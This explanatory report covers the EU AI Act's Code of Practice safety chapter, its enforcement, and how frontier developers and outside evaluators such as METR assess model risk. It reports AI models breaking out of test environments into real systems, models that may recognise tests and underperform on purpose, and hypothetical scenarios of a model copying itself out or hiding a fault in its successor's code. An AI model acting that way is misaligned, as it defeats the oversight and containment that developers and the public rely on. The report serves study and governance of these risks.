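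The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

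Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

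### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Nine of them led the safety chapter, which took nine months and several drafts. Participants sent written comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey that closed on 30 March. That draft dropped the performance indicators that earlier versions had used to measure whether companies were keeping their commitments.

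Some people objected that the process favoured large companies. Randolph Barr, a security executive quoted in AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked why the Commission had limited input to a handful of large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society had fewer chances to influence the text.

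Barr's version is hard to reconcile with more than 1,000 participants. The lobbying groups' complaint is stronger, because an hour with the drafters may well count for more than a survey response, and the number of participants does not show who got such meetings. There is a reasonable case for meeting separately with the providers, because they know how they train and test models and must carry out the commitments. But they also benefit from weak commitments, so the Commission would have answered the complaint better by publishing what each group asked for and which requests the drafters accepted.

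### What each step requires

The Code distinguishes fairly clearly between obligations and suggestions. The word "will" marks what signatories must do, while items introduced by "such as" or "e.g." are only examples. Some other measures are required unless a stated exception applies.

| Step | Methods | Participants from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | **Required:** a structured process covering five types of risk, plus four risks that every signatory must assess | **Required:** take account of relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel |
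| Write scenarios | **Required:** "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, with no method named | None named |
| Gather information that doesn't depend on the model | **Required:** gather it. **Examples:** literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts | **Examples:** expert panels, interviews with lay people, surveys, community consultations |
| Test the model | **Required:** state-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended. **Examples:** benchmarks, simulated attacks, studies of how much the model helps people | **Conditional:** independent external evaluators |
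| Model the risk | **Required:** state-of-the-art methods that build on the scenarios, with none named | None named |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | **Required:** state-of-the-art methods. **Examples of the result:** a verbal score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution | None named |
| Monitor after release | **Required:** appropriate monitoring. **Examples:** incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, watching public forums | **Conditional:** free access for independent evaluators. **Examples:** users, affected stakeholders, academics |
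| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | **Required:** written criteria and a safety margin | **Required:** describe whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision |

The steps can overlap, and signatories may have to repeat some of them. For instance, a company must use what it learns about past incidents when designing its tests.

The IEC's advice on novel risks did not specify whether the multiple techniques should address the same question or different ones. Samwald and colleagues mostly chose different questions. A signatory must combine background research, tests, modelling and monitoring, each of which contributes something different. It does not have to estimate the same risk in two ways and compare the answers, which is how the European exercises with ammonia plants revealed such large disagreements.

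The Code's provisions on outside input are much firmer for specialists than for the public. Signatories recognise in the introductory recitals the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but the steps themselves mention consulting lay people only as an example. A company could therefore follow every step without consulting any member of the public. It must say whether outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, but the Code doesn't require that they do. The company can thus accept a risk on everyone's behalf, provided it can justify its criteria to the regulator.

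The Code separates the people in a company who assess risk from those who profit from taking it. A large signatory is considered to have met this part of the Code if, among other things, the executive responsible for risk assessment does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions and turns them into a checklist. It lists four responsibilities: overseeing the risk process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the process, and giving independent assurance that it works.

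### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that can carry out long software projects by itself. One of its risks is loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Every signatory must assess loss of control, so **identifying the risk** requires no debate. The other three mandatory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for further risks, drawing on a list of possible sources. Several of these sources bear on loss of control, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, its tendency to resist changes to its goals, and its access to tools.

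The developer then **writes scenarios**. In one, the model copies itself to an outside server while working on an internal project. In another, engineers use the model to check its successor's code, and it hides a fault. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as both are appropriate.

Next it **gathers information** that would apply to any such model. It might interview security experts and search incident databases. Signatories must take account of relevant information about serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Other developers of such models would therefore need to ask whether theirs could do the same.

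The developer might test the model by putting it in a sealed copy of the company's network and seeing whether it can get out. The model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, so testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce this danger and to draw out everything the model can do. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

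The developer then does **risk modelling**, tracing how the harm could come about. In the first scenario, the model would have to obtain a password, copy its own files, avoid detection and find hardware to run on. The developer could draw an event tree, build a Bayesian network or perhaps just write several pages of prose.

To **estimate the risk**, it has to give a probability and a severity, but "unlikely" and "critical" would do.

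**Monitoring** starts when the developer releases the model. The developer might examine the model's hidden reasoning for plans to avoid oversight. If the model copied itself out of the company's systems, the developer would have to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is ten days for deaths and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

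Before release, the developer must also **decide whether the risk is acceptable**. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that this model has not reached. One tier might be "can complete some steps of an escape with human help", and the next "can complete all of them alone". The developer must leave a safety margin in case tests missed something or safeguards fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

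The results go into two documents. The Framework describes the company's general process and criteria, and the Model Report covers the particular model. The Model Report must contain a detailed justification for going ahead, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, the results of the risk modelling, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The AI Office sees both documents in full. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. METR (2025) has published an example Framework for an imaginary developer, which companies can copy freely.

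This procedure has two weaknesses for loss of control. Developers must estimate likelihood and severity, but they can define the tiers entirely by capability. They must also take the estimate into account in some way, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it, so a company could produce a careful estimate that hardly affects its decision.

The timing is also a problem. Developers must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, but during training they must run only a series of lighter tests, with deeper ones if the results warrant them. A model capable of escaping might do so during training or internal use, before the full assessment is finished. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the AI Act itself may still cover models that a company never releases publicly.

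### When outsiders must test the model

Independent external evaluators have to test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment, with two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have already gone through the full assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. A small update could meet these conditions, but they should exclude a model that clearly advances the frontier.

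The second exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, since a company that offers poor terms may attract no applicants. The AI Office would need to compare the terms with what evaluators accept elsewhere.

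Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, maintain sound security and be willing to protect trade secrets. The company chooses them, but they cannot depend on it financially or take direction from its managers. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed a system the AI Office had proposed for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts suggested clarifications, including some to the criteria for financial and management independence.

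After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office is considering an arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop on this in January 2027, and asks when a company should be able to redact or delay what these evaluators publish.

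### "State of the art" without a definition

The Code has an appendix on tests that covers scientific rigour, staff qualifications, time and computing budgets. For risk modelling, it has three short requirements in Measure 3.3. The first is to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and experts do not agree on what they are.

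The glossary clarifies the Code's requirements only a little. It defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks, and state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Companies thus set the lower standard by agreeing among themselves, and the higher one depends on a research consensus that doesn't exist. The glossary defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm, which covers both a Bayesian network with a thousand probabilities and a flow chart drawn in an afternoon workshop.

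Leaving the method open makes sense for good reasons. In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective methods an evolving challenge and want companies to advance them. A list of approved risk models written in July 2025 would have left out SaferAI's cybercrime models, which appeared that December. The four compulsory risks also need different treatment. Analysts of cyberattacks can use police records and past losses, while nobody has a baseline rate for AI models escaping human control. A rule requiring probabilities for both would produce a meaningful figure for cyberattacks but perhaps only a guess for loss of control.

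The objection is that a company can pick the method that gives the answer it wants. Suppose three defensible methods put the yearly chance of an escape at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and the company has promised not to release a model above 0.5%. If it had to choose one method at random before seeing any results, it would have a one in three chance of being allowed to release the model, but if it can try all three first, it can always report the 0.1% and pass. Differences of this size are realistic, since teams analysing the same ammonia store disagreed by much more.

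The Code offers some protection against companies fitting their methods to the results. Signatories that rely on a particular state-of-the-art process to show compliance must record why they chose it and give that record to the AI Office on request. They must also confirm their Framework at least two weeks before release. But the Framework need only describe their methods at a high level, so a company could write "we use scenario-based risk modelling" and settle the details after seeing the results.

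The flexibility argument justifies letting companies choose a technique, but not letting them choose it after they see the results. The AI Office could ask them to name the method and its main assumptions before testing starts, and to report the results of every method they tried. For the most serious risks, it could also ask for a second estimate from a separate team. These steps would make companies' reports easier to compare without tying companies to a technique that might soon be out of date.

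### Enforcement since August 2026

Whether vague terms matter depends partly on who interprets them. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool a day before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

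The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over model providers began on schedule.

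On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 obligations. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

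The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Checking a company's choice of modelling method takes skill, so a team of that size will probably have to concentrate on a few models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The guidance the Commission published in October 2026 covers evaluators and responsibilities inside companies. A similar document on risk modelling would do more to close the gap in Measure 3.3.

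### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws covering the same companies, and both laws prescribe less than the Code. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Jackson and colleagues count SB 53 among the rules that call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined.

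SB 53 handles outside input through disclosure. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties in assessments, and the report it publishes with a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer decides how much outside testing to commission, and readers can judge that decision.

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to the Californian law. It also relies on developers' own published safety plans and lets them choose their risk assessment technique, but it requires faster reporting of safety incidents, within 72 hours.

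The European Code requires signatories to have their models independently tested before release unless an exception applies, and neither state has such a requirement. But Californians can read a developer's whole framework, apart from permitted redactions, while Europeans may see only a summary of the documents sent to the AI Office. An outside expert who wanted to challenge a company's modelling method might therefore learn more from the Californian framework than from the European summary, although the AI Office receives more information than either contains.

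## How frontier AI companies assess their own models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can largely choose how they assess risk, even under the European rules. They began in 2023 with policies that tied safeguards to test results, and have since moved towards long written arguments about how much risk a model poses. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work on their premises and check some of those arguments.

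### From test scores to written arguments

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to add certain safeguards. Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023, and the policy is now at version 3.4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies also set conditions for halting development and called for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities.

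Thresholds commit a company to a response before it knows the test results, and they don't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But they depend heavily on the tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models now score close to the maximum. These tests can no longer measure how far a model's abilities exceed what the hardest task requires.

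A test score also doesn't measure risk, as Touzet and colleagues argued, and METR agrees. After having little time to examine OpenAI's o3 in 2025, METR said that capability testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*).

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company has to break its conclusion into claims and give evidence for each, so critics can challenge specific claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases.

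In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

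Anthropic took a similar approach. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 the company released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises people had relied on and that its basic principle was flexibility. A company has more room to reach the conclusion it wants with a written argument than with a fixed threshold, which makes outside review more important.

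### Anthropic's August 2026 report

The most recent example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), 186 pages long and published on 14 August. It covers the situation up to 15 July, including the models Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. The company considers three main dangers:

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings**, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
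- **Automated research and development**, where AI speeds up research so much that dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone is ready for them.
- **Chemical and biological weapons**, both known and novel, that a model might help someone make.

Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment and automated research as low, having rated misalignment risk as very low in February. It also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticised the company for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threats.

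The misalignment section looks much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims, which fit together roughly like this:

| Possible problem | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities they can use covertly | Unlikely |
| Misalignment the company already knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in all situations | Very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists |
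| Unknown, severe misalignment in some situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Risk is low |
| A danger missing from the analysis | The threat modelling is sufficient |

For the third row, Anthropic uses four lines of evidence. Two of them, experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the models' alignment, suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and an examination of how the company trained these models, suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". From all four together, Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely".

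Whether four modest findings add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and a reader starts with no view either way. If the lines of evidence are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 ≈ 0.018

That is a chance of just under 2%. But if one mistake could undermine all four, a reasonable estimate would be much closer to the 20% that the best of them supports alone. Anthropic lists one possible mistake of this kind as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would distort the results of the alignment tests, and perhaps the company's experience with earlier models too.

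This still combines methods better than most of the examples in the medical studies do. Anthropic uses tests alongside training history, monitoring of how staff use the models, computer security and human review of code. It also has Claude, its own model, review the assessment. Claude's review may catch errors of reasoning, but a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own alignment.

The most concrete failure that Anthropic disclosed involved the filters it uses to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the model or the filters would not have revealed this, because someone had to check whether the filters were on.

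### What METR disputed

METR (2026) had already found faults in the first report under the new policy. It examined the February section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because it had too few participants, its answers were too coarse and it was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

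METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed that Anthropic's argument did not support the conclusion.

METR's August review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had a similar result. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

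Much of the argument was about whether the speedup from AI had reached a factor of two. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said it was less than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

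In a separate study of Anthropic in October, METR estimated that the capabilities of the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Because the range is so wide, a yes-or-no answer about whether it has crossed the threshold depends mostly on which estimate the company picks. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since the February report, which makes its position harder to follow over time. It would do better to publish the range and say what it will do at different points within it.

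Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim if competition between developers adds to the danger, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

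The review of the misalignment section was lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

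An assessment can cause harm if it rests on a false assumption. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

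These tests measured what a model could do to a simulated target. They were safe only if the network was closed, and testers could not tell from the results whether it was. A successful attack on a real computer looks the same in the results as one on a simulated computer, so a more serious accident would produce a higher score.

The false assumption weakened two safeguards at once. The closed network was supposed to contain the model, and the model's own restraint might have helped if the network failed. But a model has less reason for restraint if it treats its surroundings as unreal. Engineers who counted the two safeguards as independent would have overlooked a common-cause failure. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

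Checking the equipment directly would have been the simplest way to catch the mistake. Before each run, an engineer could try to reach an outside computer from inside the test setup and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. An alarm on outgoing traffic would detect connections that appear later.

System-theoretic process analysis, one of the techniques recommended to AI companies in 2023, could have led the engineers to the same idea. They would have listed "stop the test" as a control action, asked what might prevent someone from doing it in time, and noticed that nobody would know the network was open. A bow tie diagram might have helped less, because it could simply have shown "isolated network" as a barrier.

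The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face arose during development, long before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before its release would have come too late. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Forecasters and members of the public could not have found the open connection either, since they had no way to inspect it.

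The disclosures were part of the reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also had to change its rules. In May 2026 it had written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and Europe, drawing on risk management standards. The framework covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)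 reported.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is the kind of check that Anthropic's tests needed, because it does not rely on anyone believing that the network is closed.

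Google DeepMind gives thresholds a larger role. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework calls them critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Internal councils approve the plan for dealing with the risk.

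The difference between the two companies matters most when a test fails to detect a danger. If a test result triggers the safety case, a model whose danger the test misses may not get that closer examination. A review at every stage happens whatever the test shows, but reviewers who see only the same test results may still reach the same wrong conclusion.

### How often would the tests miss something?

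The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, criticised company frameworks of this kind in 2025. It said they rarely address how likely they are to miss a danger, or what risk remains after safeguards are in place.

The meaning of a passed test depends on how likely the model was to have the dangerous ability before testing and how often the test catches that ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches the ability 90% of the time, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of having it. If the test catches it only half the time, the chance is 11%. Readers can't estimate this remaining chance if a company reports that its model passed but not how often the test catches the ability.

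Anthropic's August report addresses part of this criticism by providing much more than a threshold and a score. The company rates the remaining risk and lists ways it could be wrong, such as covert abilities stronger than it believes or behaviour that changes suddenly as models grow. But the list does not show how likely these mistakes are, and as with the collider reports, the chance of a flaw in the assessment may matter more than the stated risk.

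Companies could estimate part of the miss rate by experiment. SaferAI planted false figures in its cybercrime model to see whether an expert would notice. In the same way, engineers could train hidden flaws into several models, give testers these models along with some sound ones, and count how many flaws they found. This would measure how well the tests detect flaws that engineers can imagine, but would probably overestimate how well they detect other flaws.

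A broad set of tests is valuable, but comparisons between companies can overlook how often all of the tests would miss the same thing. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its varied work with outside testers.

### What the assessors can see and publish

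Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic). The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about the report, and he advised it to request one next time.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer form of review, begun in October, in which METR staff receive access like an employee's. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

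In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ considerably, as three of the arrangements show. The details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the two companies.

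| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| **Access** | Like an employee's, with internal tools and equipment | Limited to an agreed scope | A few models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning and selected tests |
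| **What the company can hold back** | Certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto a report | Confidential information, and it can request a delay | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment and will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including those the public cannot see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management.

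OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the pilot falls far short of that (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

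In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. The limits on conversation seem to be the most serious shortcoming, because an employee might mention that a filter is off or a network is open, while a document written for assessors will usually describe how the system is supposed to work.

METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its reviews of the two risk reports show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its disagreement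 but cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement with METR to the placement of bank examiners inside the banks they supervise. The examiners act for a public authority with legal powers over the bank. METR's staff have no such mandate, and nobody elected or appointed them to represent the people who would bear the risk.

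METR can judge whether a model speeds up research by 1.5 times or by two, but not whether the public should accept the resulting danger. Its agreement that a risk is "low" does not mean the risk is low enough to accept. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The public has no part in any of these steps. Transluce acknowledges that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".
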